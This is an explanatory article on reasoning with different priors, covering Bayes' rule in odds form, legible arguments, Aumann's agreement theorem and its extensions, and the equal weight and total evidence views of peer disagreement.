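# Arguing with someone who has a different prior: legible arguments about hard-to-test claims

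## Priors, evidence and legible arguments

Two people can reason carefully about the same evidence and still disagree, often because they held different beliefs at the start. In statistics and philosophy, a person's prior is their degree of belief in a claim before considering a piece of evidence, and their posterior is their degree of belief afterwards. Researchers in statistics, economics and epistemology (the philosophical study of knowledge and belief) study how much evidence it takes to bring the beliefs of people with different priors closer together, and what such people can usefully offer each other when strong evidence is years away.

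People in a dispute tend to blame the other side's conclusion on a lack of ability or sincerity, as *Why Conclusions Diverge from the Same Observations* (2026) points out, and then they rarely make new observations or compare their models of the situation. Probability theory allows a less insulting explanation, in which neither person may have made a mistake.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule describes how a piece of evidence should change a degree of belief. It is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a racehorse at odds of 7 to 5 has 7 chances in 12 of winning. The rule is then:

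posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For a medical test, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) explains, it is the share of sick people who test positive divided by the share of healthy people who do. In symbols, for a claim H and evidence E:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

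Suppose Ruth gives a claim a probability of 50%, Tom gives it 0.1%, and both then learn of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20. Ruth's odds go from 1:1 to 20:1, or about 95%. Tom's go from 1:999 to 20:999, or about 2%. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly and agree on how strong the evidence is, but the gap between their probabilities has grown from about 50 percentage points to about 93.

Logarithms make this clearer because they turn the multiplication into addition. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is added to the logarithm of the prior odds, so a given piece of evidence shifts everyone by the same distance on the log-odds scale, wherever they began. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, a page from an online mathematics reference, uses this point to explain what "strength of evidence" means. In base-10 logarithms, Ruth starts at 0 and Tom at about −3. The evidence adds 1.3 to each, so they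 remain about three units apart, and Ruth's odds are still 999 times Tom's.

No quantity of agreed evidence will change that factor of 999. It does come to matter less, since close to certainty a large difference in odds is a tiny difference in probability. If more evidence of the same strength arrives, each piece independent of the others, the likelihood ratios multiply:

| Pieces of evidence | Combined likelihood ratio | Ruth | Tom | Gap (percentage points) |
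|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 50 |
| 1 | 20 | 95% | 2% | 93 |
| 2 | 400 | 99.8% | 29% | 71 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 99.99% | 89% | 11 |
| 4 | 160,000 | 99.999% | 99.4% | 0.6 |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives a general bound. If someone initially finds the rival claim K times more plausible, evidence that favours the claim by a factor of more than K/ε will push the rival's probability below ε. Tom's K is 999, so getting his doubt under 1% takes a combined likelihood ratio of about 100,000. The pieces of evidence also have to be independent, so four newspaper reports of one experiment count roughly as one.

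Doctors have to reason as Tom does, though his 2% may look stubborn. Arbital gives the example of an HIV screening test that detects 99.7% of infections and gives a false alarm for 0.2% of healthy people, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of about 500. If 1 in 100,000 blood donors carries the virus, a donor who tests positive still has less than a 1% chance of carrying it. Evidence can change any prior except exactly 0 or 1. Those values are infinitely far out on the log-odds scale, so adding a finite amount of evidence leaves them unchanged.

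### Three sources of disagreement

Ruth and Tom had the same information and agreed on the likelihood ratio. People in real disputes may differ in their information or likelihood ratios as well as their priors. Finding out which is useful because each difference has a different remedy.

When people disagree because they have different information, the solution is to share it. *Topological Obstructions to Shared Priors* (2025) gives a test for whether two people's beliefs could have come from the same prior and different information. They must agree on the relative probabilities of the possibilities they both still consider. For example, suppose one detective has ruled out the butler and another has ruled out the cook. If both think the gardener is twice as likely as the maid to be the culprit, pooling what they know could bring them to one view. If one thinks the gardener is more likely and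 the other thinks the maid is, their different discoveries about the butler and the cook don't explain the disagreement.

Different priors are harder to deal with. One remedy is more evidence, in the quantities just described. The other is to ask what the priors rest on, since few people choose them arbitrarily. *Inductive Logic* treats a prior as a judgement of plausibility that may draw on how common a thing is, how simple the explanation is, or whether a credible mechanism exists. People can argue about all of these. Much of what someone calls a prior comes from older evidence that the other person may never have seen.

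Two people can also know the same fact but assign it different likelihood ratios, meaning they disagree about how strongly it counts as evidence. A blood count bears on a diagnosis only in light of a belief about how the disease affects the blood, so two doctors who differ on that will read the same laboratory report differently. Similarly, people who differ in how much they trust a source will give its claims different weight. In these cases, it is useful to argue about the background belief, or to agree before a test on what each hypothesis predicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that scientists often design experiments so that the likelihoods are known in advance, for instance because the hypothesis logically entails a certain result. Any dispute that remains after such an experiment must come from what people believed beforehand.

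Economists have tried to measure how much each source contributes to disagreement. Patton and Timmermann (2010), in *Why do forecasters disagree?*, used a monthly survey of about 26 professional forecasters who predicted American growth and inflation from 1991 to 2008. They reasoned that private information about the current economy is of little use in forecasting two years ahead, because growth and inflation drift back towards their averages. Disagreement at that range should therefore reflect different beliefs about the long run. Disagreement was widest at 24 months, where the spread of growth forecasts was about six times the spread at one month. It also persisted from year to year. At horizons of a year or less, a forecaster in the most optimistic third on growth had a 63% chance of staying there the following year, compared with 33% by chance alone. Patton and Timmermann concluded that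 the forecasters disagreed mainly because they had different priors or models, and that different information played a minor part.

Lahiri and Sheng (2008), in *Evolution of forecast disagreement in a Bayesian learning model*, extended this division using data from several countries. Priors explained nearly all of the disagreement in forecasts made 24 months ahead, but only 30% one month ahead. Different interpretations of the same public news explained almost none of it at 24 months and 70% at one month. These proportions probably don't apply to other kinds of dispute, because macroeconomic forecasters all read the same official statistics, which leaves little room for differences in information. Cookson and Niessner (2020), in *Why Don't We Agree?*, found that disagreement among investors on a social media platform came equally from different information and different interpretations. The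 finding that priors matter most when the answer is a long way off is more likely to apply elsewhere.

### Hard-to-test claims

A claim is hard to test when no evidence available soon has a large likelihood ratio that both sides accept. There may be nothing observable in the next few years that is much more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. Or one side may already have evidence it considers decisive, while the other distrusts the instrument or the people who used it. So whether a claim is hard to test depends partly on who is arguing and on the date. For example, a forecast of inflation two years ahead is hard to test now but will be easy to test in two years.

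Many claims in the dispute over existential risk from AI (the risk that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) are hard to test. *Why They Disagree* (2025) compared the chains of premises behind optimistic and pessimistic conclusions and classified the root disagreements. About 40% were about what causes what, 26% were about forecasts, and 11% were about values. Forecasts made up only about 11% of all the premises, so they were a disproportionate source of disagreement. The two camps therefore differ mostly over matters of fact, but many of these are facts about the future, and strong evidence about them could arrive too late to be useful.

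### Legible arguments

When people can't expect strong new evidence, they have to argue from what they already know. In 2022, the writer Elizabeth Van Nostrand proposed that being easy to argue with is a virtue separate from being correct. She calls it epistemic legibility. An argument is legible if the other person can find, check and dispute each of its supporting claims and steps. For example, an estimate of England's national income in 1700 is legible if it names the method and the source of the tax records used, even if the figure is nonsense. The claim "Historically, England was rich" may well be true, but it isn't legible because it gives no figure, method or source to check.

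Van Nostrand's example of a legible work that she thinks is false is *Mindset*, in which the psychologist Carol Dweck argues that praising children for effort serves them better than praising them for ability. Because Dweck reported what the experimenters said to each group of children, the blogger Scott Alexander could object that the treatment was only a few words in one sentence, far too little to produce such large effects. Van Nostrand's contrasting example is a short essay that claims anyone who wants to coordinate thousands of people has about five words to do it with. She finds the underlying idea obviously right, but the essay gives no evidence or reasoning that a doubtful reader could examine.

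Illegible arguments take doubters longer to check. Early in the covid pandemic, by Van Nostrand's account, American and international health authorities held that the virus could not be airborne because its particles were larger than 5 microns, without citing a source for the threshold. Someone eventually spent dozens or hundreds of hours tracing it, probably to research on tuberculosis, which has to get deeper into the lungs than most pathogens. A reference would have saved most of that work. A missing definition can also make a claim hard to check. Van Nostrand tried to check the date that James C. Scott's *Against the Grain* gives for the first walled, territorial state, and soon found a walled city 3,000 years older. She couldn't tell whether this contradicted the book, because Scott had not yet said what he counted as a state.

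A legible argument lets people with different priors find where they disagree. If Ruth believes a claim because of a report, Tom can say that he hadn't seen the report, that he doesn't trust it, or that he accepts it and still finds the claim too improbable. If she gives no grounds, he has to imagine and answer every ground she might have. It also helps if Ruth marks which of her points are evidence and which are only illustrations. Van Nostrand's test for evidence is whether she would change her mind if the point turned out to be false. A question whose answer would change someone's view of the main claim is a crux, and a long argument may have only one or two.

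Making an argument legible takes time and can make it dull, among other drawbacks, and an argument that is legible to one audience may be useless to another. Van Nostrand praises an essay by the historian Bret Devereaux on the helots, the enslaved population of Sparta. Devereaux reports that Sparta's magistrates declared war on the helots every autumn so that any full citizen could kill one with impunity, whereas Athenian and Roman law treated killing a slave as murder. He gives ancient sources for several of his facts and infers that Spartan slavery was brutal even by the standards of its time. He assumes throughout that slavery is wrong, which is sensible because hardly any modern reader needs persuading. Someone who did not think slavery wrong could confirm every reference and still have no reason to think worse of Sparta. An argument for that person would have to start by arguing that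 slavery is wrong.

### Inferential distance

An argument can also fail because the inferential distance is too great, meaning that too many unfamiliar steps separate what the listener already accepts from the conclusion. *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives the example of a biologist who defends evolution as the simplest explanation. A physicist who grew up on the history of science from Newton to Einstein finds this persuasive at once. Someone without that background finds it only mildly interesting and thinks the biologist is arrogant for relying on it so heavily, while the biologist decides that non-scientists are idiots. In terms of Bayes' rule, the physicist assigns a large likelihood ratio to a theory's simplicity, and the other listener assigns one close to 1.

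Yudkowsky advises starting from what the audience already accepts and laying out every step from there. He thinks people habitually go back one step when they need to go back several, and he traces the habit to life in small hunter-gatherer bands, where everyone had the same background knowledge. He offers no data for this explanation, but the advice doesn't depend on it.

Distance and legibility are separate. A proof in advanced mathematics may cite a source for every step and still take an outsider years to follow, while the claim "England was rich" is easy to understand but impossible to check. When the distance is too great to cover, Van Nostrand asks only that readers know they have not understood. The main danger is technical terms that look like ordinary English. She once watched a friend use "common knowledge" in its technical sense (something everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone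 knows, and so on) with a listener who thought it meant widely known facts, and neither noticed the misunderstanding until she stepped in.

### Giving reasons and moving people

Other methods can change a mind faster than laying out premises. In *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, Scott Alexander (2017) responded to an article by the journalist Tim Harford, who had argued that facts do little against a bold and memorable lie. Alexander defended logical debate as an "asymmetric weapon", because under good conditions it works better for the side that is right, while rhetoric and violence work for whoever is better at them. He allowed that such conditions may never occur in real life. LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons* has since recorded the term for that forum's users.

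The likelihood ratio can be used to distinguish reasons from other means of persuasion. A reason is something the speaker could less easily have produced if the claim were false. A speaker can use a slogan, a threat or a moving story chosen for its effect whether or not the claim is true, so the fact that it stirred the listener has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should not change the listener's odds. Legibility helps the listener tell whether the speaker has given a reason.

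Robert Fogelin claimed in 1985 that some disagreements are "deep" and cannot be resolved by any rational means, a view he attributed to Wittgenstein. *Wittgenstein and the Logic of Deep Disagreement* accepts that argument works differently in such cases but maintains that it is still crucial to settling them, using examples mainly from Wittgenstein. Ruth and Tom's disagreement is far from deep in this sense because, although they are a factor of 999 apart, they agree about what would count as evidence.

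## Two people with the same prior compare estimates

Ruth and Tom stayed far apart because they began with different priors. Theorists have more closely studied the case in which two people begin with the same prior, learn different things, and then tell each other their estimates but not their evidence. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that such people cannot knowingly go on disagreeing. People who do so must therefore break at least one of his assumptions, and much of the later work has tried to find out which ones matter.

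### Aumann's theorem

The theorem is that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. This is true even if they have quite different information and neither knows what the other has seen.

The proof needs an exact definition of what each person knows. A state is a full description of how things might be, and an event is a set of states. Each person has an information partition, which sorts the states into groups. They can tell which group contains the true state, but not which state in that group is true. In *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (2015), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives the example of someone who is equally likely to be an old man, an old woman, a young man or a young woman. Suppose Ann learns the person's sex and Ben learns their age. If the person is an old woman, Ann's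 group is {old woman, young woman} and Ben's is {old woman, old man}. Ann gives a probability of 100% that the person is a woman, and Ben gives 50%.

Someone knows an event if it holds in every state of their group. Common knowledge is more demanding, because the event must hold in every state of a set that combines groups of Ann's and Ben's. We build this set by starting with Ann's group, adding every group of Ben's that overlaps it, then every group of Ann's that overlaps the result, and continuing until there is nothing new to add. It contains every state that Ann thinks possible, or thinks Ben may think possible, and so on without end. In the example, the set includes all four kinds of person, so nothing about the person's age or sex is common knowledge.

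The proof is short. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ann's estimate is 1/3. Then her estimate is 1/3 in every state of the common-knowledge set. That set consists of whole groups from Ann's partition, and the event has a probability of 1/3 within each group, so it has a probability of 1/3 over the whole set. But the set also consists of whole groups from Ben's partition. If it were common knowledge that his estimate was 1/2, the event would have a probability of 1/2 over the same set. Under a single prior, an event has only one probability over a given set, so the estimates cannot differ. Aumann called the result "mathematically trivial" once the framework was in place, and said he published it with some diffidence.

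He also illustrated this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start out thinking every bias equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. Once they exchange these estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. Working this out is harder if neither knows how many tosses the other had. Three heads in four tosses also gives an estimate of 2/3, so a listener can't tell whether the estimate is based on one toss or four. They would then have to exchange revised estimates, perhaps several times.

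### An exchange in nine states

In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), the economists John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis recall that when they came across Aumann's paper as students in 1977, neither they nor their adviser, Kenneth Arrow, could believe it. In 1982 they proved that two people with the same prior who take turns announcing their estimates will agree after a finite number of announcements, provided the number of states is finite.

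An example from 1982 has nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9. Ann's groups are {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9}. Ben's are {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} and {9}. They each estimate the probability of the event {3,4}. The true state is 1, so the event has not happened. Ann's group is {1,2,3}, and one of its three states belongs to the event, so she estimates 1/3. Ben's group is {1,2,3,4}, and two of its four states belong to the event, so he estimates 1/2.

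| Announcement | States it rules out | Why | Ann's group afterwards | Ben's group afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 | In these states Ann would have said 0 | {1,2,3} | {1,2,3,4} |
| Ben: 1/2 | 5, 6 | In these states Ben would have said 0 | {1,2,3} | {1,2,3,4} |
| Ann: 1/3 | 4 | Ann would now have known the state was 4 and said 1 | {1,2,3} | {1,2,3} |
| Ben: 1/3 | None | | {1,2,3} | {1,2,3} |

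Ben changes his mind because Ann did not change her estimate after hearing his. If the state were 4, her group would have been {4,5,6}, and his estimate of 1/2 would have ruled out 5 and 6, leaving her certain that the state was 4. Because she repeats 1/3 instead, Ben can rule out state 4.

Ann and Ben both knew both numbers before anyone spoke. Ann could see that Ben's group had to be {1,2,3,4}, which gives 1/2. Ben could see that Ann's group was either {1,2,3} or {4,5,6}, and both give 1/3. But Ben did not know that Ann knew his number, because he could not rule out state 4, where she would have thought he might say 0. So both knew the estimates, but the estimates were not common knowledge, and the theorem did not yet apply. Aumann's own paper has a four-state example of the same difference between what both people know and what is common knowledge.

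Aaronson explains the difference with a puzzle about muddy children. In the simplest version, two children each see mud on the other's forehead but can't see their own, so both know that at least one forehead is muddy. A teacher says this aloud and asks whether either child knows that her own forehead is muddy. Neither does. When the teacher asks again, both do, because each reasons that if her own forehead were clean, the other would have known the answer the first time. The teacher's remark mattered because it turned a fact both children already knew into common knowledge, which let each learn from the other's silence.

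The exchange of estimates has to end because each informative announcement splits at least one group of states into smaller ones. People who never forget can't merge the groups again, and a finite number of states can be split only a finite number of times.

### What such conversations look like

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that two people with the same prior can each repeat a different estimate for any number of rounds and then suddenly agree. In their 2023 paper, they proved more generally that any finite sequence of alternating estimates could have come from two rational people with the same prior, provided that whenever one claims complete certainty, the other agrees at once. In one of their examples, both people say 1/4, repeat it, and then jump to 3/4.

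So the fact that two people keep repeating themselves does not prove that either is irrational or that their priors differ. But the states in these examples are specially arranged to produce this pattern, and nobody has shown that everyday stubbornness arises this way.

*The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) gives an example in which Ben puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Ann answers that she thinks it is 90%. If they share a prior, then before Ben replies, Ann should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average. It might turn out to be 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows, but she shouldn't be able to predict whether it will be higher or lower than hers. If she could, she would already have a reason to move her own estimate in that direction.

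Hardly anyone has such expectations when arguing. Most people would correctly predict that a friend with the more conservative opinion will still hold it after hearing a liberal reply. One conversation in which neither person changes their mind could be a fluke of the kind Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis constructed. But flukes can't explain why people reliably stay on their own side across a large number of disputes, so at least one of Aumann's assumptions must fail in most real arguments.

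### Agreement without pooled information

In the nine-state example, Ann and Ben end up knowing only that the state is 1, 2 or 3, which is what they would have known if they had shown each other their evidence. Exchanging estimates doesn't always reveal as much as sharing evidence. A forum review of the 1982 paper, also called *We Can't Disagree Forever*, gives a simple example. Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in private and estimate the probability that the two results match. Both estimates are 1/6 whatever they rolled, and this is common knowledge, so exchanging estimates tells them nothing new. But if both rolled a six and Alice told Bob her result, he would be certain that the results match.

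This takes an exact coincidence. If the dice are slightly uneven, so that each face has its own probability, Alice's estimate will depend on what she rolled, and Bob can work out her roll from the number. The 1982 paper proves that cases like the fair dice are rare in this sense. Lehrer and Samet (2011), in *Agreeing to agree*, found that an agreed estimate strictly between 0 and 1 can be common knowledge only if it is also common knowledge that neither person can tell from their own information whether the event happened. The dice rollers meet this condition, but two companies would not if each knew only its own results and they were discussing whether the first made a loss while the second made a profit. If the first company made a profit, it would already know the answer.

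People can also start with equal estimates and both have reason to change them. The same review describes a coin that is equally likely to favour heads or tails and lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. Someone tosses it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one toss, chosen at random and separately, so they may have seen the same one. Both see heads, and both say there is a 90% chance that the coin favours heads. When Abigail announces her estimate, Benjamin learns that she saw heads too, perhaps on the other toss, and raises his own to about 94%. If they told each other which toss they saw, they would end at 90% if it was the same toss and at about 99% if it was not. If they had just split the difference between their opinions, they would have stayed at 90%.

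Two people can also reach agreement without getting closer to the truth. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1997), a survey of this literature, describes two scientists who both give a proposition a probability of 75% and then each run a different experiment. The first scientist's estimate rises to 86% and the second's falls to 71%. After they share these estimates, the first moves to 78% and the second to 88%, so the first now has the lower estimate. After one more round, both settle on 78%. The proposition is false, so they ended up slightly further from the truth than when they started, even though both reasoned perfectly.

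These cases give a reason to use legible arguments even between people who share a prior. In principle, an estimate summarises everything the speaker knows, but in practice the listener has to work backwards from the number to what the speaker might have seen. According to the review, a person who tries this is likely to get stuck. It is usually easier for both people if the speaker states the observation.

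### The number of messages

Two people with the same prior would agree if they told each other everything they knew, but Aaronson found in his 2005 paper that a short conversation can be enough. He had set out to prove his suspicion that honest, rational people disagree because they don't have time to share everything they know.

He asked for approximate agreement. Let ε be the largest gap between the two estimates that counts as agreement, and let δ be the acceptable probability of missing it, calculated from the shared prior. Aaronson proved that if two people take turns announcing their estimates, they need at most

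1/(δε²)

messages before their estimates are within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. To agree within 25 percentage points with a probability of at least 75%, they need at most 64 messages. To agree within 10 points with a probability of 90%, they need at most 1,000. The bound is the same whether they know ten relevant facts or ten million.

The proof tracks the average square of the current estimate over all states, weighted by the shared prior. When one person hears the other's estimate and updates, this average rises by the average squared gap between the listener's new estimate and the one just announced. As long as the gap exceeds ε with probability at least δ, each message raises the average by more than δε². Estimates lie between 0 and 1, so the average cannot exceed 1 and can rise by that amount at most 1/(δε²) times.

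The messages can also be crude. Ann and Ben can each imagine an eavesdropper who shares their prior and hears everything they say but has no private information. If they report only whether their estimate is well above, well below or close to the eavesdropper's, the number of messages is still of order 1/(δε²), though with a much larger constant factor.

Working out what to say is the hard part. A world that takes 10,000 bits to describe has 2 to the power of 10,000 possible states, and an ideal reasoner would need a probability for each. Aaronson devised a procedure by which people with limited computing power could imitate ideal reasoners so well that no observer could tell the difference. The amount of computation doesn't depend on how much they know, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). Even for the undemanding target of agreeing to within 25 points with 75% probability (δ = ε = 0.25),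 the expression in the exponent is about 262,000. Aaronson called the procedure "still not practical".

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) raises two questions that the bound leaves open: when people can reach agreement with a feasible amount of computing, and when the estimate they agree on is roughly correct. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) makes progress on the first with procedures that don't require a known prior and that run in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Accuracy is a harder problem because δ is a probability under the shared prior. If that prior is badly wrong about the world, the two people may find themselves in a state that both considered almost impossible, where the bound guarantees nothing.

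Aaronson concluded that the length of conversations was not the main obstacle to agreement. He thought this made Aumann's theorem stronger, because it brings us back to the question of where different priors come from.

### Almost common knowledge

Perfect common knowledge is a demanding condition, since Ann may be slightly unsure whether Ben heard or believed her. In 1989, Dov Monderer and Dov Samet replaced knowledge with strong belief. A person p-believes something if they give it a probability of at least p (Pacuit and Yang, 2025, *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*). Something is common p-belief if everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone does, and so on. Zvika Neeman refined the original result to show that if people with a common prior have common p-belief in each other's estimates, those estimates can differ by at most 1 − p. The largest possible gap is five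 percentage points when p is 0.95 and zero when p is 1, as in Aumann's theorem.

Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, prove a similar limit that also covers quantities on a continuous scale and conversations over a noisy channel. They use two small numbers, also called δ and ε, to describe a situation in which the estimates are nearly common knowledge. δ measures how imperfectly each person can recognise that they are in the situation, and ε is the chance that, in that situation, the estimates differ from what they are supposed to be. The gap between the estimates is at most (2δ + ε)/(1 + δ) if 3δ + 2ε is at most 1. If both numbers are 0.05, the gap is at most about 14 percentage points.

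Their paper also covers people who give ranges, as most people do in practice. If Ann and Ben share a prior, and it is common knowledge that her estimate lies in one range and his in another, the ranges must overlap. So if Ann openly says "5 to 10%" and Ben says "30 to 50%", and both fully understand and believe each other, they can't have started from the same prior and both updated by Bayes' rule.

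Ziv Hellman's *Almost Common Priors* (2013) relaxes the assumption that people share a prior. It defines a distance between priors and shows that if this distance is small, estimates that are common knowledge must be correspondingly close. The choice of distance matters, because priors only a fraction of a percentage point apart can lead to very different conclusions. Suppose one person gives a claim a probability of 0.1% and another gives it 0.0001%. After evidence for the claim with a likelihood ratio of 100,000, the first is at 99% and the second at 9%.

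Together, these results make it hard to blame a wide disagreement on minor miscommunication. If the only problem is that people are 95% sure of each other's estimates instead of certain, their estimates should still end up close.

### Hidden assumptions

The philosopher Harvey Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2014), found a weakness elsewhere. Aumann's proof requires more than a common prior and common knowledge of the estimates. It also requires common knowledge of four further things:

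- that a particular prior is the one they share
- that each of them updates it by Bayes' rule
- that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it
- that each of them updates only on things that are true

Lederman shows that weakening any one of these can allow people with a common prior to disagree while their estimates are common knowledge. In his examples, all four things are true of the people involved, including that they share a prior and update correctly, but they don't have common knowledge that all four are true.

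Suppose Ann and Ben have the same prior, but Ann isn't sure of that. When Ben gives a low estimate, she can attribute it to a pessimistic prior instead of to something he has seen. The less she thinks his estimate reflects evidence, the less reason she has to move towards it. Ben can treat her high estimate the same way.

This is compatible with the work on almost common knowledge, which suggests that the theorem is robust, because the two lines of work relax different assumptions. Monderer and Samet let people be slightly unsure of each other's estimates, but in their model everybody uses the same prior in every state, so nobody can doubt that the others use it. Lederman allows that doubt, which is probably the more common of the two in real disputes. After an hour's argument, people usually know what the other person thinks, but they may well doubt that the other person started from a sensible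 prior or reasoned well from it.

Lederman's examples of reasonable disagreement are scientists who have debated for decades and jurors who have deliberated at length. On his account, the scientists might share a prior without common knowledge that they do. Their disagreement therefore doesn't prove that rational people can have different priors, although some philosophers take such cases as proof.

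### What recent work changes

Since 2025 several papers have examined whether the theorem holds under weaker assumptions. Pacuit and Yang extend the common p-belief result from probabilities to more general measures of plausibility, so the conclusion doesn't require people to have precise numerical beliefs. *Aumann's theorem beyond ontology* (2026) drops the assumption that there is a true state unchanged by observation, an assumption that is in doubt in quantum physics.

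The most relevant change for people arguing about one question is to the common prior itself. Aumann requires two people to agree in advance about the probability of every state. *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement* (Yang and Brandenburger, 2026) replaces this requirement with local consistency, which applies only to the situation the two people are in. The two people must assign the same probabilities given the smallest body of information that includes the true state and that both could have. They may disagree about everything else. Local consistency, together with two conditions on how each person's certainties fit their information, rules out open disagreement. So two people with very different views of the world could still be bound to agree on a particular question, if they would interpret the same facts about it in the same way.

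Yang and Brandenburger also show how agreement can fail between people with the same prior. There are four states, a, b, c and d, and Alice and Bob are both certain at first that the state is d. The true state is b. Alice learns that it is b or c, and Bob learns that it is a, b or c. Both had given what they learned a prior probability of zero, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine what to believe after such an event. Alice becomes certain of b and Bob becomes certain of c, so she gives b a probability of 1 and he gives it 0, and each is certain of the other's opinion. Yang and Brandenburger trace the failure to a gap between information and certainty, because Alice acts as if she knew the state was b when her information tells her only that it is b or c. The example also suggests that a shared prior may not help two people interpret an event that neither had allowed for.

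### When the priors differ

Aumann's theorem does not apply to Ruth and Tom, even though they have the same information and their estimates of 95% and 2% can be common knowledge. The proof fails at its last step because their priors weight the same set of states differently and so give different probabilities for the same event.

Talking would still help them if one knew something the other didn't, but it might not bring them to agreement. In the nine-state example, suppose only Ben's prior changes, so that he considers state 3 eight times as likely as each of the others, and both people know this. Ann still says 1/3. Ben's group is {1,2,3,4}, so he says 9/11, or about 82%. Ann repeats 1/3, which rules out state 4, and Ben goes down to 8/10. They now have the same information and understand each other's positions, but they remain at 33% and 80%. Ben's odds are eight times Ann's, which is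 exactly the difference in their priors.

When two people keep disagreeing, they can't infer from Aumann's theorem whether their priors differ. One of them may be reasoning badly, may doubt the other's honesty, or may not have taken in what the other thinks. Aumann observed that people who respect each other often disagree heartily, and that this might count against the view that all differences in probability come from differences in information. But he thought the evidence was inconclusive, because even people who respect each other's judgement may suspect each other of systematic bias. Whether rational people ought to share a prior is a separate question.

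Betting gives a more direct test. Ruth and Tom would both bet £100 at even odds on the claim, since she expects to gain about £90 and he about £96. Two people with the same prior who cared only about the money could not both openly expect to profit, because each would take the other's willingness to bet as a sign of unfavourable information. A bet that both sides still want after a full discussion is therefore good evidence that their priors differ, provided they are reasoning well and understand each other. Later work by Yossi Feinberg and by Samet proved the converse for a finite number of states: if there is no bet from which people could all openly expect to profit, their beliefs could all have come from one prior.

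*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) studies how many messages people and AI systems would need to agree if they had to reach a common prior first. Reaching that prior can take a number of messages proportional to the number of possible states, which is enormous for any realistic question. After that, the number of further messages does not depend on the number of states, as in Aaronson's bound. The method also works by giving everyone finer and finer information, and for a hard-to-test claim, the participants may run out of information to share long before their beliefs fit a common prior.

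People with different priors can learn more from each other if they report how much their estimates changed as well as their final estimates. Suppose Tom hasn't seen Ruth's evidence, and she tells him that it took her from 50% to 95%. He can work out how strong she found it and, if he trusts her judgement, apply the same likelihood ratio to his own prior. He can't do this if she tells him only that she is at 95%, because she might have started at 90% and seen evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2, or started at 1% and seen evidence with a ratio of nearly 1,900.

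## The restaurant bill: is disagreement itself a reason to change your mind?

The agreement theorems concern people who have seen different evidence. Philosophers ask a related question about people who have already shared their evidence. If Tom has seen everything Ruth has seen and reasons as carefully as she does, does his disagreement alone give her a reason to change her mind?

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines five friends who finish dinner, agree to add a 20% tip and split the total equally. Two of them work out the shares in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. They have done this many times, and when their answers differed, each was right equally often. Neither is more tired or has drunk more wine, and both feel as sure as usual. Christensen thinks each should now treat $43 and $45 as roughly equally likely.

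Being good at arithmetic doesn't change this. Suppose each friend gets 99% of bills right and their mistakes are independent. Each should be 99% confident before hearing the other's answer. But when their answers differ, usually just one of them has made a mistake, and it is equally likely to be either. Each answer then has just under a 50% chance of being right, and there is about one chance in 200 that both are wrong.

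### The equal weight view

The friends are epistemic peers, meaning that they are equally well informed and equally good at judging the question. The equal weight view is that people should give a peer's opinion the same weight as their own. The simplest way to do this is to split the difference. Kelly's *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* rejects the view but illustrates it with an agnostic who puts the probability that God exists at 50% and an atheist who puts it at 10%. On this view, if they are peers, both should move to 30%.

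Christensen defends moving towards a peer's answer by asking what the friends should think before they do the sum. Both would say that if their answers differ, they are equally likely to have made the mistake. Once the answers do differ, each finds their own calculation convincing. But each could have foreseen that, so it is no reason to think the other is more likely to be wrong.

Adam Elga defended the equal weight view in 2007 with an example about two equally good judges who watch a long series of horse races and never learn the official results. If one of them could reasonably be 70% confident of being right whenever they disagreed, then after enough disagreements she could be almost certain that she was the better judge. Yet she would only have compared her opinions with his and assumed that hers were usually correct. Elga calls this absurd, and his argument is hard to answer if the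 two really were peers at the start.

Kelly agrees that two people who disagree about who won a very close race should suspend judgement. He denies that this favours the equal weight view, because his own view also implies this. The two people only glimpsed the finish, so they have little evidence besides their two impressions, whereas jurors and scientists can go back to a body of evidence.

Giving a peer's opinion equal weight can make you more confident than either of you was, rather than splitting the difference. Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, describes someone who is 92% confident of a claim, having lowered their confidence a little in case they made an error, and then learns that a peer is 91% confident. The peer's opinion makes an error less likely, so the first person's confidence should rise above 92%.

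### The total evidence view

Kelly mainly objects that the equal weight view leaves out the evidence. Suppose two peers study the same material, which supports a probability of 20% for some claim. One reads it correctly and says 20%, while the other misreads it and says 80%. If they split the difference, both end up at 50%, whatever the material showed. In another of his cases, the evidence supports 30%, but one peer says 70% and the other says 90%. The equal weight view implies that they become reasonable by meeting and settling on 80%, even though both of their original opinions were baseless.

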